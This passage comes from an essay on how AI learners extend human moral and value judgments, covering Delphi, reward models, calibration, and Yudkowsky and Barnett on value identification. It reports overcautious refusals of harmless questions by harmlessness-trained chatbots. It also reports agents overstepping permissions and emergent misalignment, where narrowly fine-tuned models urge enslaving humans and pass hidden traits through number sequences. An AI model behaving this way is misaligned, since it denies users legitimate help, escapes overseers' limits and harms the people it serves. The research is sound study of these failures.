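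Defenders of shapelessness can use the same example. Roberts (2011) explains in *Shapelessness and the Thick* that they are committed to holism and particularism. Holism is the view that a feature which counts against one act may count in favor of another, and particularism denies that morality depends on general principles. On their view, another fact could always reverse the verdict again, and there is no formula for identifying such facts in advance.

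Jackson, Pettit and Smith also argue that predicates apply to things because of how those things are, so things that share a predicate must be alike in some way. This argument is less convincing. The letter to the widower could be cruel because of its timing and the joke because of its content, with no other likeness between them. Tsu (2013), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, also rejects the argument and concludes that shapelessness remains tenable.

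The argument from learning is much harder to dismiss. A child's brain takes in light and sound and produces the verdict "that's cruel", so some process gets from descriptions to verdicts. But it doesn't follow that a different kind of learner would find the same pattern in the same examples.

Steiner (2019), in *How to get value learning and reference wrong*, compares teaching an ancient Roman to recognize horses with teaching him to recognize potassium-40. With some gestures and broken Latin, you could get him to sort horses from other things, even though a computer program that recognizes horses might be enormous. Potassium-40 is physically much simpler, but you would have to teach him a lot of science before he could recognize it. In effect, his brain has a short code for "horse" and a long one for "potassium-40", though the reverse might be true for another learner.

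Fifty acts labeled "cruel" or "not cruel" fit far more rules than anyone could consider, so a child who learns the word from them must ignore nearly all of those rules from the start. A learner that ignores a different set of rules could see the same 50 acts and never consider the right rule. So people's agreement about which acts are cruel is evidence of a pattern that learners built like people can find, and partly evidence about how people are built.

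A machine that lacks human tendencies may still be able to learn about them. People leave a great deal of evidence about what upsets them and why. A system that studies this evidence can build a model of human concerns, and the definition of "cruel" may be fairly short in terms of that model. The system would be in the position of the atheist anthropologist, which McDowell allows. An outsider who sees only letters and verdicts, however, cannot learn the pattern.

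Steiner warns about learners that get very good at this. The rule that best explains a set of human examples is "the things humans would give as examples", which includes their mistakes. If people can't tell a realistic plastic strawberry from a real one, that rule counts plastic strawberries as strawberries.

### Smiles, poisons and a diamond

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that would learn to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then value it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would be unlikely to mistake those for happy people.

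In "Magical Categories" (2008), Yudkowsky argues that telling a tiny smiley face from a human face is easy, but deciding whether the smiley face should count as a smile is not. Suppose the training pictures are three human smiles, marked yes, and various frowns, cats and vehicles, marked no. A rule that counts tiny smiley faces as smiles fits these pictures as well as one that doesn't.

The problem so far is Goodman's riddle, but Yudkowsky also explains why the human category is hard to guess. He calls a category unnatural if its boundary depends sensitively on what people value. A person dismisses the tiny faces because they lack what people value in smiles, but the same person would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling when sorting paintings.

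In a companion essay he makes a similar point about poison. One poison destroys a kidney, and another destroys most of the brain but leaves enough for the body to go on breathing in a hospital. Both destroy an organ, but most people would call only the second one fatal because they care much more about brains than about kidneys.

Yudkowsky also describes labels as a shadow of the values behind them, one that reveals a consideration only if it affected some label. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could teach a system to tell the two apart, but not whether it was murder to end life support for Terri Schiavo. Schiavo was an American woman with severe brain damage whose husband and parents fought in court over her feeding tube until 2005. No ancient Greek was ever in her condition, so people's views about it couldn't have affected the labels.

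Hibbard has turned out to be largely right about the smiley faces. Today's language models easily recognize that a molecular smiley face isn't a happy person. They learned from text in which people explain what they want happiness for, which is far richer evidence than labeled photographs. (Yudkowsky separately worries that a machine that classified every smile correctly might still wire people's faces into permanent smiles. That worry is about what a machine pursues, which can differ from what it knows.) Text helps less with the Schiavo case, because it mostly shows that well-informed people disagreed.

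Robert Miles, another AI safety researcher, argues that the problem also affects factual questions. Some safety proposals try to avoid values altogether by training a system to answer factual questions about a plan, such as "Is the diamond on the pedestal?", and leaving people to decide whether to go ahead. Miles argues that a system trained only on factual answers can't reliably extend them to very strange situations. People revise their concepts in such situations, and how they do so depends on their values, which these proposals deliberately leave out of the training data.

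Suppose a jeweler and a widow each own a diamond, and each answers thousands of questions about whether it is on its pedestal. Both say yes when the diamond is there and no when a thief has taken it or swapped it for glass. Then a system considers a plan that would take the diamond apart and build an identical one from different carbon atoms. The jeweler wants a stone to sell, so he would say the diamond is still on the pedestal. The widow might well say it is gone, because her husband gave her the original when he proposed. Their disagreement would come from what each wanted the diamond for, which their earlier answers don't reveal.

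A stranger example is turning a dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Moving a dog or turning it around does it no harm, but a mirror-image dog couldn't live on ordinary food and would starve. Is such a dog healthy on the first day, when all its organs work? A system that knew enough biochemistry could predict the starvation without knowing anything about values. But the change would have countless other effects, and without some idea of what people want for their dogs, the system wouldn't know that starvation was the one to mention.

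How much this matters depends on the concept. The AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) discusses "mass" after special relativity. The old concept could become rest mass, which doesn't depend on speed, or relativistic mass, which grows with it. The two are practically equal at everyday speeds, so centuries of measurements fit both. Physicists mostly settled on rest mass because it is more convenient. A system that chose relativistic mass would do little harm as long as it made its choice clear, but the wrong choice about the widow's diamond destroys something she can't replace.

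*Implications of automated ontology identification* poses the point as a puzzle. If a system could be certain to extend human concepts safely, using only answers to objective questions, where would it have learned which extensions are safe? One commenter answered that the system could assume a true boundary and extend the concept cautiously toward it, and asked why it couldn't simply answer the easy questions. That is sensible as long as the widow and the jeweler agree, but once they disagree, there is no single true boundary to approach.

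### Inferring one value from another

De Font-Reaulx is more hopeful, because he thinks a learner can work out people's purposes. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he doesn't know, would not want a scorpion in the bedroom. He has no record of the cousin's behavior around scorpions, but he infers this from the cousin's likely concern for health and bodily integrity. In the same way, people can tell that others would want to avoid a catastrophe that has never happened.

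The inference works because people value many things as means to other things. De Font-Reaulx writes the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

where r(o) is the value that o has in itself and each x is something that o makes more or less likely. The impact of o on x is the expected value of how x turns out if o happens, minus the same expected value if o doesn't happen.

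His example is Miriam, who is considering a flu vaccine. Suppose having the flu is worth −100 to her and not having it is worth 0, and she believes the vaccine would cut her risk from 15 to 5 percent. Her expected value is −5 with the vaccine and −15 without it, so the impact is 10. If a sore arm is worth −2 to her, the vaccine is worth 8. If she thought she was already immune, the impact would be zero and the vaccine would be worth −2.

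A learner can also reason backwards, from actions to desires. If it sees Miriam get the vaccine, it can infer that she wants to avoid the flu, and then predict that she will keep away from a coughing colleague. De Font-Reaulx argues that standard methods lose this structure because they give each outcome a single score. They might record that Miriam likes being vaccinated but have no way to predict from this that she will avoid the colleague.

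This helps a great deal with the changed bank account. The owner plausibly made her 20 refusals because she doesn't want to spend money and get nothing for it. If she paid a thief, she would get nothing and still owe the supplier, so the assistant can predict that she would refuse. The format-and-amount rule fits the same refusals, but it is hard to think of anything she wants that an invoice's layout would bring about.

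The model's most serious limit is that it only passes value from one outcome to another. The chain has to end in things the person values for their own sake, and a learner must get those from somewhere else. Sending the reminder to the widower might bring in the money sooner, but the owner rejects it because it would be cruel. She may value his not suffering, but she is quite willing to give the director of the late-paying company a bad week. To predict her verdicts, the learner has to know whose suffering counts and when, which is most of what it was trying to learn.

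Different chains can also explain the same habit. The owner pays one-person businesses first, perhaps because she feels for them or because they might otherwise stop working for her. Only the first reason would apply to a one-person business that she never plans to use again.

Scorpions and catastrophes are easy cases because nearly everything a person values counts against them. When a person's values conflict, the answer depends on how much weight each has, and a learner can identify every value correctly and still get the weights wrong.

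### Choices that the past does not settle

There may not always be exact weights to find. Suppose the owner needs someone to fit out a new office. Hallam, the joiner, does beautiful work slowly, and a larger firm does plain work quickly. She has thought about it and finds neither better. If they were exactly equal, a $50 discount from Hallam would settle the matter, as it would between two identical desks, but it doesn't. So neither option is better, and they aren't equal. Chang calls such options "on a par" and thinks this makes some choices hard.

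Perhaps instead one option is better by more than $50 and the owner can't tell which, or "better" is too vague to give an answer here. Ignorance probably explains many hard choices, but it is a less convincing explanation when someone knows both options thoroughly and still can't decide.

If Chang is right, a reward model of the usual kind cannot represent the owner's position. The Bradley–Terry model gives two options equal scores when the choice between them is evenly split. Suppose the owner is evenly split between Hallam and the firm, and remains so when Hallam offers the discount. Then Hallam must have the same score with the discount as without it, because both scores equal the firm's. The model will predict that the owner is as likely to choose Hallam without the $50 discount as with it.

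In Chang's view, a person who faces a hard choice can commit to one of the options. If the owner commits to Hallam, she becomes someone who cares more about craft than about speed, and this gives her a reason she didn't have before. Her answer didn't exist until she made that commitment, so it couldn't have been found in her past judgments. Chang therefore wants AI systems to bring in a human specifically for hard choices, and regards the human's answers as part of how human values develop.

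An approval predictor could still use the owner's sentimentality to estimate a 70 percent chance that she picks Hallam, and its forecasts might prove accurate over many such choices. But if the assistant simply hires him, she hasn't committed to anything, and she may have little patience when the work runs three weeks late.

Hard choices are difficult to recognize in practice. Offering the owner a small discount on one option would distinguish a hard choice from a tie, since the discount would settle a tie, but not from a choice she hasn't thought about enough.

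## How trained models extend human judgments

Most moral judgments are much easier than the owner's choice between Hallam and the larger firm. Nearly everyone thinks it is good to help a friend and bad to help a friend spread fake news. Researchers can collect millions of judgments like these, train a model on them, and test it on situations that nobody has judged.

### Delphi

The best-known attempt is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in October 2021. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes training a language model on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations, mostly from educated white Americans. Delphi's verdicts matched people's 92.8 percent of the time on situations it had not seen in training. OpenAI's GPT-4, given no examples, matched them 79.5 percent of the time.

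Delphi reached 86.9 percent accuracy after training on only 0.1 percent of the examples, so the language model it was built on must already have favored many of the categories people use.

Delphi also handled context fairly well. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations in which added details complicate a simple act. Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction as people's. When the researchers also counted how far it moved, agreement fell to 74.5 percent.

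Visitors to the public website soon found much worse cases. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* describes how Delphi accepted spending $15,000 or even $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, and objected only at $15 billion. Other visitors easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocide verdicts, and within days the site carried a disclaimer. According to Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, the researchers admitted that Delphi struggled with unlawful acts, such as running a red light when in a hurry. They gave "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as an example of a query that leads Delphi to make mistakes people rarely make.

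These errors are flagrant but not random. Creating jobs counts in favor of a plan, so a learner should soften its verdict somewhat when "if it creates jobs" is added, but it softens it far too much. In everyday situations a good purpose often excuses a minor wrong, and the training data contained few cases that set a benefit against an enormous harm. Presumably nobody had thought to ask about genocide and jobs because the answer is so obvious, and records of past judgments tend to leave out the cases people would find easiest.

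The 92.8 percent figure could not have shown this, because the test situations came from the same collection as the training situations, while the visitors chose different kinds of cases.

Jiang and colleagues also looked for errors about particular groups. They combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3 percent of them overall, but roughly 6 percent of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the statements said that people "should have" a right, the figure fell to 0.2 percent. One likely reason is that "have the right" can describe either how the world is or how it ought to be, and poor people often can't exercise rights they legally have.

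More data helped with some of this. The researchers collected human verdicts on queries the public had used to trip up Delphi, and retraining on them cut the 1.3 percent to 0.7 percent. They also built a version that checks Delphi's predictions against ten general moral principles. That version did 3.7 percentage points better on morally extreme queries from the public and 2 points worse on ordinary ones. Well-chosen examples can correct a bad proxy, as one $6,000 invoice would have done for the owner's assistant, but someone has to find the cases where the proxy fails.

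### Small changes in wording, large changes in meaning

Language models can also match people's moral judgments closely without being trained specifically on such judgments. A 2023 study by Dillion and others found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and people's ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets of ratings rose and fell together perfectly.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that the models were responding to familiar wording. They changed a few words, sometimes a single letter, in each of 30 of the scenarios to change its meaning greatly. Then 374 Americans rated either the original or the reworded set, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and four models rated both.

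| Original | Reworded | People's average rating | GPT-4o-mini's average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame him | to shave him | −2.94, then 0.48 | −3.90, then −3.82 |
| Campaigned to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60, then −1.35 | 3.86, then 3.81 |
| Found a briefcase and looked for its owner | looked for its key | 3.36, then −0.47 | 3.64, then 3.74 |
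| Set traps to kill stray cats | to kill rats | −2.78, then 1.24 | −3.96, then −1.59 |

Every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher on the original scenarios, but at between 0.46 and 0.64 on the reworded ones. Rewording a scenario moved people's ratings by 2.20 points on average, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 1.25 for Centaur. Centaur is a version of Llama that other researchers had trained to predict what people do, using about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments, but that training made almost no difference here.

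Judgments of the original scenarios fit both the hypothesis that people condemn acts of a certain kind and the hypothesis that they condemn acts described in certain words. Both categories are projectible, since descriptions of cruel acts tend to contain cruel words. The two hypotheses predict different ratings for the reworded scenarios, and the second predicts GPT-4o-mini's ratings much better.

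Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalize by similarity of text rather than of meaning. That seems too strong, since Llama's and Centaur's judgments shifted more than half as far as people's did, and even GPT-4o-mini responded differently to cats and rats. Some of the new scenarios were also very odd, such as closing an elevator door on an elderly mosquito. A model could treat that as an error, although the instructions warned that strange wording was not a mistake. The four models were also well behind the best available in 2025.

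Later studies of other models have had mixed results. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, asked members of the public and six models to analyze moral dilemmas, and had nearly 600 other people compare the answers in pairs. For 12 dilemmas from published research, no model did worse than the public on any of the five skills tested, and GPT-4o did better on four.

The second experiment used 12 unpublished stories. The researchers removed morally loaded language and left the relevant facts mixed in with irrelevant ones. Three of the six models now did significantly worse than the public at picking out what was morally relevant. The weakest was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose score implies that assessors would prefer its answer to a member of the public's about 41 percent of the time. That gap is modest, and the models were compared with the best of several human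 answers for each story, not with an average person's. The models showed no such weakness in drawing conclusions from the features they had picked out. Working out which features matter is much of the task in a novel case, whereas in published dilemmas they are already clear.

A model can also reach the same verdicts as people on a different basis. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) compared how people and five models judge whistleblowers. The models broadly reproduced some of the patterns in people's judgments, but they attributed more public spirit and less hostility to the whistleblowers than people did. In four of the five models, a whistleblower's competitive motives also had less bearing on the verdict about their character. This difference might never show in ordinary cases, but if an employee reported a colleague's fraud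 mainly to get her job, these models would probably judge him more favorably than people would.

Context and emotion also affect moral judgments. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that people became more willing to break a rule when the researchers added a personal relationship, an emotional appeal or a practical benefit, and that the relationship had the largest effect. Models put more weight on explicit practical justifications. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026), adding emotion to a scenario moved models' ratings by up to 1.2 points on a seven-point scale and reversed as many as 20 percent of their yes-or-no verdicts. More capable models were less affected. This may make their judgments better without making them better at predicting human judgments, since people's moral judgments also vary with their feelings.

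Some evidence suggests that newer models are not better at predicting people in every respect. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports on a large study which found that training a language model to be a helpful assistant makes it worse at imitating people, and that this effect has grown with each generation. Developers want an assistant to be more patient and better informed than most people, including an owner making decisions at the end of the work week.

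### Reward models that agree until the answers change

Few developers train models directly on moral verdicts, but the reward models they train have the same problem. In 2023 Jacob Eisenstein and others trained several reward models on the same human comparisons of answers, varying only the random choices in training. The models were about equally accurate on familiar kinds of answers. Their scores diverged on answers from a system trained to get high scores, because those answers were unlike the ones people had compared.

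*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports a similar result for ten reward models trained separately on one dataset. The variance in their scores for the same answer averaged more than 4, so a typical score was around two points from the group's average. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a two-point gap between two answers raises the predicted preference for the higher-scoring one from 50 to 88 percent. The gaps between answers also varied from model to model, so the spread was more than a harmless tendency of some models to score everything higher.

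These ten learners had the same data and nearly the same prior, but chance differences in training determined which rule each one learned.

Disagreement between models shows that something is uncertain, but errors they share are harder to notice. Eisenstein and colleagues found such shared errors, so averaging several models reduced the problem without eliminating it. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about later attempts to combine models.

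*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) used a reward model for harmlessness to train chatbots. When the researchers gave harmlessness a lot of weight, the chatbots refused to answer questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The reward model gave these refusals high scores, but a second reward model, which had not been used to train the chatbots, penalized them. Presumably the first had learned from many comparisons in which the question was dangerous and people preferred the refusal. Refusing and avoiding harm coincided in those cases, just as the usual format and honest work did among the owner's invoices, but refusing to answer the yogurt question doesn't avoid any harm.

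*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) calls a reward model unstable on a pair of answers if someone can reword them so that the model's preference flips while their content and people's preference stay the same. Such a model responds to changes that don't matter to people, whereas GPT-4o-mini, in Schröder and colleagues' scenarios, ignored changes that did. In both cases, the model differs from people in which wordings it treats as alike.

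### Narrow training with broad effects

Experiments on emergent misalignment give the clearest evidence about which categories language models naturally use to generalize. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole the answer didn't mention.

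The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time, as the researchers expected. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. In some answers it wrote that AI should enslave humans, and in others it gave violent or illegal advice. On a selected set of ordinary questions, 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The figure was about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1 after the same training.

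Two hypotheses fit all 6,000 examples:

- Write insecure code when someone asks for code.
- Behave like an assistant that means its users harm.

A control experiment shows that insecure code alone was not enough to produce the broad effect. Betley and colleagues used the same code but had the user ask for it, for example to teach a class about security. That model did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did one trained on secure code. The researchers suggest that the difference came from the intention the examples implied. An assistant that hides a security hole from a trusting user probably means harm, while one that supplies a hole on request is being helpful.

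Most people would extend the examples in much the same way. A customer who discovers that a contractor has secretly sabotaged her software will also distrust his medical advice. Malice resembles one of Boyd's clusters, because people who betray others in one way are more likely to betray them in another, and these traits appear together in the human writing that a model learns from. So "means harm" is a projectible category, and the broad rule is not gerrymandered. The result surprised the researchers because they had thought the task was about code.

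Some other details look less human. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on number sequences generated by a model instructed to be evil, so numbers such as 666 and 911 appeared often. The misalignment was strongest when the test questions were formatted like the training examples. Likewise, the models trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when they had to write them as Python code. A person would not expect a question's format to affect whether the one answering it is malicious. These models seem to have learned a category that combines a character with a context.

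Sometimes people can't see the evidence for a category at all. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed 34 numbers with bad associations, including 666 and 911, but training on the remaining sequences could still make another model misaligned. Like the faint patterns in altered photographs, something in those numbers was projectible for the networks but meaningless to people.

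Late in 2025, some of the same researchers called a wider family of such effects "weird generalization". A model they trained to use outdated names for birds began to answer unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century, citing the telegraph as a recent invention. A person who learned the same names would not generalize this way. Old bird names appear mostly in old books, alongside old facts, so "text from the 19th century" is a very useful category for a system that learned by predicting text.

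### Why the broad rule is easier to learn

Researchers can train a model to be harmful in only one domain, but it takes deliberate effort. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and others did so by penalizing any change in the model's behavior elsewhere. They still found that the broadly harmful solution fit the training examples better than the narrow one and held up better under random changes to the model.

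Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for narrow solutions in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* by trying 29 schedules for how fast the model learned at different stages of training. If a narrow solution were as easy to find as a general one, some of these runs should have reached it by chance. None of the schedules fit the training data as well while leaving the model better behaved overall, though the test used only one model and one domain.

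Zhang and colleagues also recorded the model's internal activity on the test questions before any harmful training. From that activity alone, they could predict which questions would later get the most misaligned answers. So the model's existing way of grouping questions influenced where the harm spread. This is direct evidence that a trained network has a prior, and that people can partly read it before the harmful training.

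The most popular explanation is that the model already represents various personas, which it learned from human writing. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) takes this view, and Betley and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers located a "toxic persona" feature and changed how misaligned a model was by adjusting its internal activity. A model may only need to strengthen an existing persona to learn the broad rule, whereas the narrow rule also requires learning when not to use that persona. The broad rule would then be shorter to express in terms of the model's existing representations, even though "write insecure code" sounds simpler in English.

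*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) tested what happens when a model is trained while playing an assigned character, such as "Playful Mentor" or "Competitor". The paper measures narrowness in percentage points, where a high number means that bad behavior stays with the character that learned it. When the researchers first trained the model to respond as Competitor the way it normally does, the narrowness of cheating on tasks fell from 34.6 points to 2.0. What a model learns in one role evidently spreads further if that role is close to its usual self.

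This spread is often predictable. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that how often a model shows a trained trait inside the training domain frequently predicts how often it shows the trait outside it. Standard methods for limiting how much a model changes reduced both rates together, so they limited the spread mainly by weakening what the model learned. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* reports that harmful behavior spreads more readily between prompts that share an underlying structure.

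Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models and found it consistently in only two, both very large. Stopping training early avoided it in most cases while keeping over 90 percent of the performance on the intended task. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work, because misalignment and skill at the task developed together in the model they followed. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misalignment through narrow training, but found it brittle and suggests that superficial features of the data, such as answer length, may explain part of it.

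The effect is probably real but less general than the first reports implied. The ten models that were mostly unaffected provide little reassurance, because *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also found that larger models were more severely affected.

The version of the experiment most relevant to approvals involves reward models. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers from narrow areas of advice, with the harmful answer marked as better. These models then preferred harmful answers to general questions too, while reward models trained on harmless pairs did not. An approval predictor could plausibly generalize in the same way from a careless owner's decisions. If she had approved a few dozen plainly fraudulent invoices, the predictor might learn that she doesn't check invoices, or it might learn that she doesn't mind fraud, which would affect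 its predictions about far more than invoices.

Models can also extend permissions too far. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission for something their overseers had not allowed. An instruction, like the log entry "location: allowed", fits both a broad permission and a narrow one. People seldom say which they mean, because other people can usually tell.

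### Whether models have already identified human values

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that language models had largely solved what he calls the value identification problem, which many people had expected to be hard. The problem is to create a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones about as well as a person can. Barnett thought GPT-4 was already close, because it usually gave sensible answers when someone described a situation and asked what would be good or bad. He concluded that people who had stressed how complicated human values are should become more optimistic, though he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values or that the whole problem of alignment was solved.

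He had in mind Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines a machine that can bring about any outcome someone specifies. A man in a wheelchair asks it to get his mother, who is trapped in a burning building, as far from the building's center as possible. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the sky. If he forbids explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each added condition leaves out something else he cares about, such as her health, her state of mind or the family dog. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes all of human morality.

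In a note from May 2024, Yudkowsky says the story was about how much someone would have to get a superintelligence to want, not a prediction about what AI would fail to understand. The machine in the story isn't an AI and understands nothing. He says it would obviously be false to claim that a superintelligence couldn't predict human values.

Barnett replies to this type of answer that there were always two difficulties, specifying the right function and getting a system to act on it, and that progress on the first still counts. A model that can identify bad outcomes in words would have advised the man against pressing the button. Others objected that GPT-4's judgment may be good only in familiar situations, and that a powerful system searching for whatever the model rates highly could find something bizarre. Barnett thinks this standard is too demanding, because nobody can say exactly what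 a utopia should look like, and a system that followed common-sense morality would consult people before doing anything drastic and irreversible.

The experiments support Barnett on everyday cases. Models matched people's ratings of the original scenarios almost perfectly, and they analyzed published dilemmas at least as well as the public. Even emergent misalignment is some evidence for his view, because a model trained to write code with hidden security holes could hardly become malicious unless it had learned well how human vices go together.

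They support him much less for unusual cases. GPT-4o-mini would have told the man that freeing rightfully convicted prisoners was admirable. Newer models are surely better at such examples, but a test that uses familiar cases can't measure how much better. A system with great power would also create many situations that no one has judged. What a model says when asked can also differ from the reward signal developers use in training. A chatbot can explain that a question about yogurt is harmless, while the reward model used to train it rewards it for refusing to answer.

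Emergent misalignment is good evidence for Yudkowsky's distinction between knowing and wanting. Betley and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge which answers were misaligned. The model that gave the misaligned answers was GPT-4o fine-tuned on a few thousand coding examples, none of which taught that enslaving humans is good. It gave these answers even though it very probably still had the knowledge to recognize what was wrong with them.

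The same experiments suggest that a model's knowledge and its goals are less separate than Yudkowsky's reply implies. The behavior the model learned depended on the concepts it already had, and a model with no concept of malice could not have learned to be malicious from code. Good behavior may spread in a similar way. Betley and colleagues describe work by OpenAI researchers in which further training on a fairly small number of harmless examples made a misaligned model much better behaved, even when the examples came from an unrelated domain.

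## Calibration and flagrant error

Researchers judged most of these models by how often their verdicts matched people's. A system that acts on its own predictions also needs a reliable estimate of how likely each one is to be right. If an assistant gives each of 100 payments a 95 percent chance of approval, its estimates are well calibrated if the owner would approve about 95 of them.

The usual standard is calibration. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, gives the example of a forecaster who assigns a probability of 30 percent to various events. The forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, 30 percent of those events happen, and if the same holds for every other figure. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, states the condition for yes-or-no outcomes. Let Y be 1 if the person approves and 0 if they refuse, and let p̂ be the forecast.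 Then the forecasts are calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | p̂) = p̂

A forecaster is calibrated if, among all the cases that receive a given forecast, the share that the person approves equals the forecast. This condition applies to averages, so it does not determine what happens in any single case. *The calibration question* (1984) therefore treats calibration as a feature of a forecaster's whole body of opinion, not of an opinion about one event.

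A predictor can be calibrated while using almost no information. The owner approved 200 of her 220 invoices, so a program that gave every invoice a 91 percent chance of approval, without reading any, would be calibrated on her record.

### Right on average and wrong on every novel case

Suppose 1,000 invoices arrive and the assistant forecasts a 95 percent chance of approval for each. The owner approves the 950 ordinary invoices and refuses the other 50, which come from thieves who have put new accounts on familiar suppliers' invoices. The assistant is perfectly calibrated, because she approved exactly 95 percent of the invoices, but it was confidently wrong about every novel case.

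A better assistant might have forecast 100 percent for the ordinary invoices and 0 percent for the thieves'. It would be perfectly calibrated too, so calibration alone doesn't distinguish the two assistants. Their Brier scores, which measure the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, are 0 for the better assistant and 0.0475 for the other. But 0.0475 still looks very good next to the 0.25 that an assistant would get by forecasting 50 percent every time, because the 950 easy cases dominate this average as well.

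The 95 percent figure also depends on the mix of cases. If thieves discover that the assistant pays them and start sending half of all the invoices, its 95 percent forecasts will come true half the time, even though the assistant has not changed.

Good average calibration is achievable. *WildReward* (2026) describes a reward model with a calibration error of 2.76 percent on a standard benchmark. This measure groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. The researchers used half of the benchmark to adjust the model's confidence and the other half to test it, so both involved the same kind of case. The assistant in the example would have an error of zero on this measure.

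Calibration is harder to maintain on unfamiliar material. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) studied reward models that estimate the chance that partly finished reasoning will reach the right answer. Without adjustment, the models consistently overestimated this chance. The paper's adjustment method largely removed the bias, but the existing methods it tested did poorly on competition mathematics problems unlike those used for the adjustment.

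### Why a learner expects to be calibrated

A learner can't use its own beliefs to check whether it is calibrated. Dawid proved that a Bayesian forecaster who learns the outcome of each forecast before making the next is certain, under its own prior, that it will be well calibrated in the long run. This holds for any prior, so a learner that strongly favors the progus rule is just as sure of its future calibration as one that favors the owner's rule. Dawid saw this as a problem for the theory that coherence is all one can ask of a forecaster, since real forecasters are often miscalibrated and ought to be able to allow for it.

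Oakes (1985) added that no prior can guarantee its own calibration. An owner could make any predictor miscalibrated by approving whenever its forecast of approval was below 50 percent and refusing otherwise.

Feedback also matters. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, found that a coherent forecaster who knows all the earlier outcomes always expects to be calibrated, but one who doesn't know them expects this only under further conditions. An assistant that asks the owner about every invoice gets an answer every time. Once it starts paying some without asking, it gets feedback on those only if somebody complains, and a thief who sent a fake invoice won't complain about being paid.

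### The ten barrels

In a December 2015 discussion with the AI researcher Paul Christiano about whether predictions could stand in for a person's answers, Yudkowsky imagined a row of ten barrels. A person can look inside each barrel, but the AI can't. The first nine hold red balls, and the person says "red" for each one. The tenth holds white balls. The AI predicts "red", and the person shouts, "No, you fool! Red is nothing like white!"

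One standard way to put a number on the AI's prediction is Laplace's rule, which treats every possible share of red barrels, from none to all, as equally likely beforehand. Under that assumption the probability of nine reds in a row is 1/10 and the probability of ten is 1/11. After nine reds, the probability of another is therefore

(1/11) / (1/10) = 10/11

or about 91 percent.

Now suppose the AI meets 11,000 sequences that begin with nine barrels of red balls, and that its forecasts are calibrated. About 10,000 of the tenth barrels will hold red balls and about 1,000 won't. If the AI answers "red" every time, it will make about 1,000 mistakes, each obvious to anyone who looks into the barrel. "Red" is still its best answer, because any other guess would be wrong at least 10,000 times.

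These are flagrant errors, meaning mistakes that are obvious to the people whose judgment the learner was predicting. Whether an error is flagrant depends on what those people see and care about, not on whether a good modeller could have foreseen it from the learner's data. An engineer who reviews the AI's log will find that 91 percent was a sensible forecast, but the person at the barrel will still be right to call the answer absurd. Yudkowsky thinks humans should stay in the loop precisely because a sensible forecast could turn out to be flagrantly wrong in some critical new case.

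He says the contents of the barrels represent "reflectively stable" or philosophical degrees of freedom that are not fully correlated. A question is of this type if minds that start with different answers could each think about it at length and keep their answers. Many questions of value may be like this. Suppose a joiner dies halfway through a job and his family sends a bill for the part he finished badly. The assistant may know exactly how the owner feels about late work, poor work and overcharging, but that need not determine how she feels about a bereaved family, even if the answer is obvious to her.

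The metaphor makes the learner's position look worse than it usually is, because the learner in it has only the nine answers to go on. A language model has read a great deal about how people treat the bereaved, so it would probably do much better than Laplace's rule.

### A feature the learner cannot see

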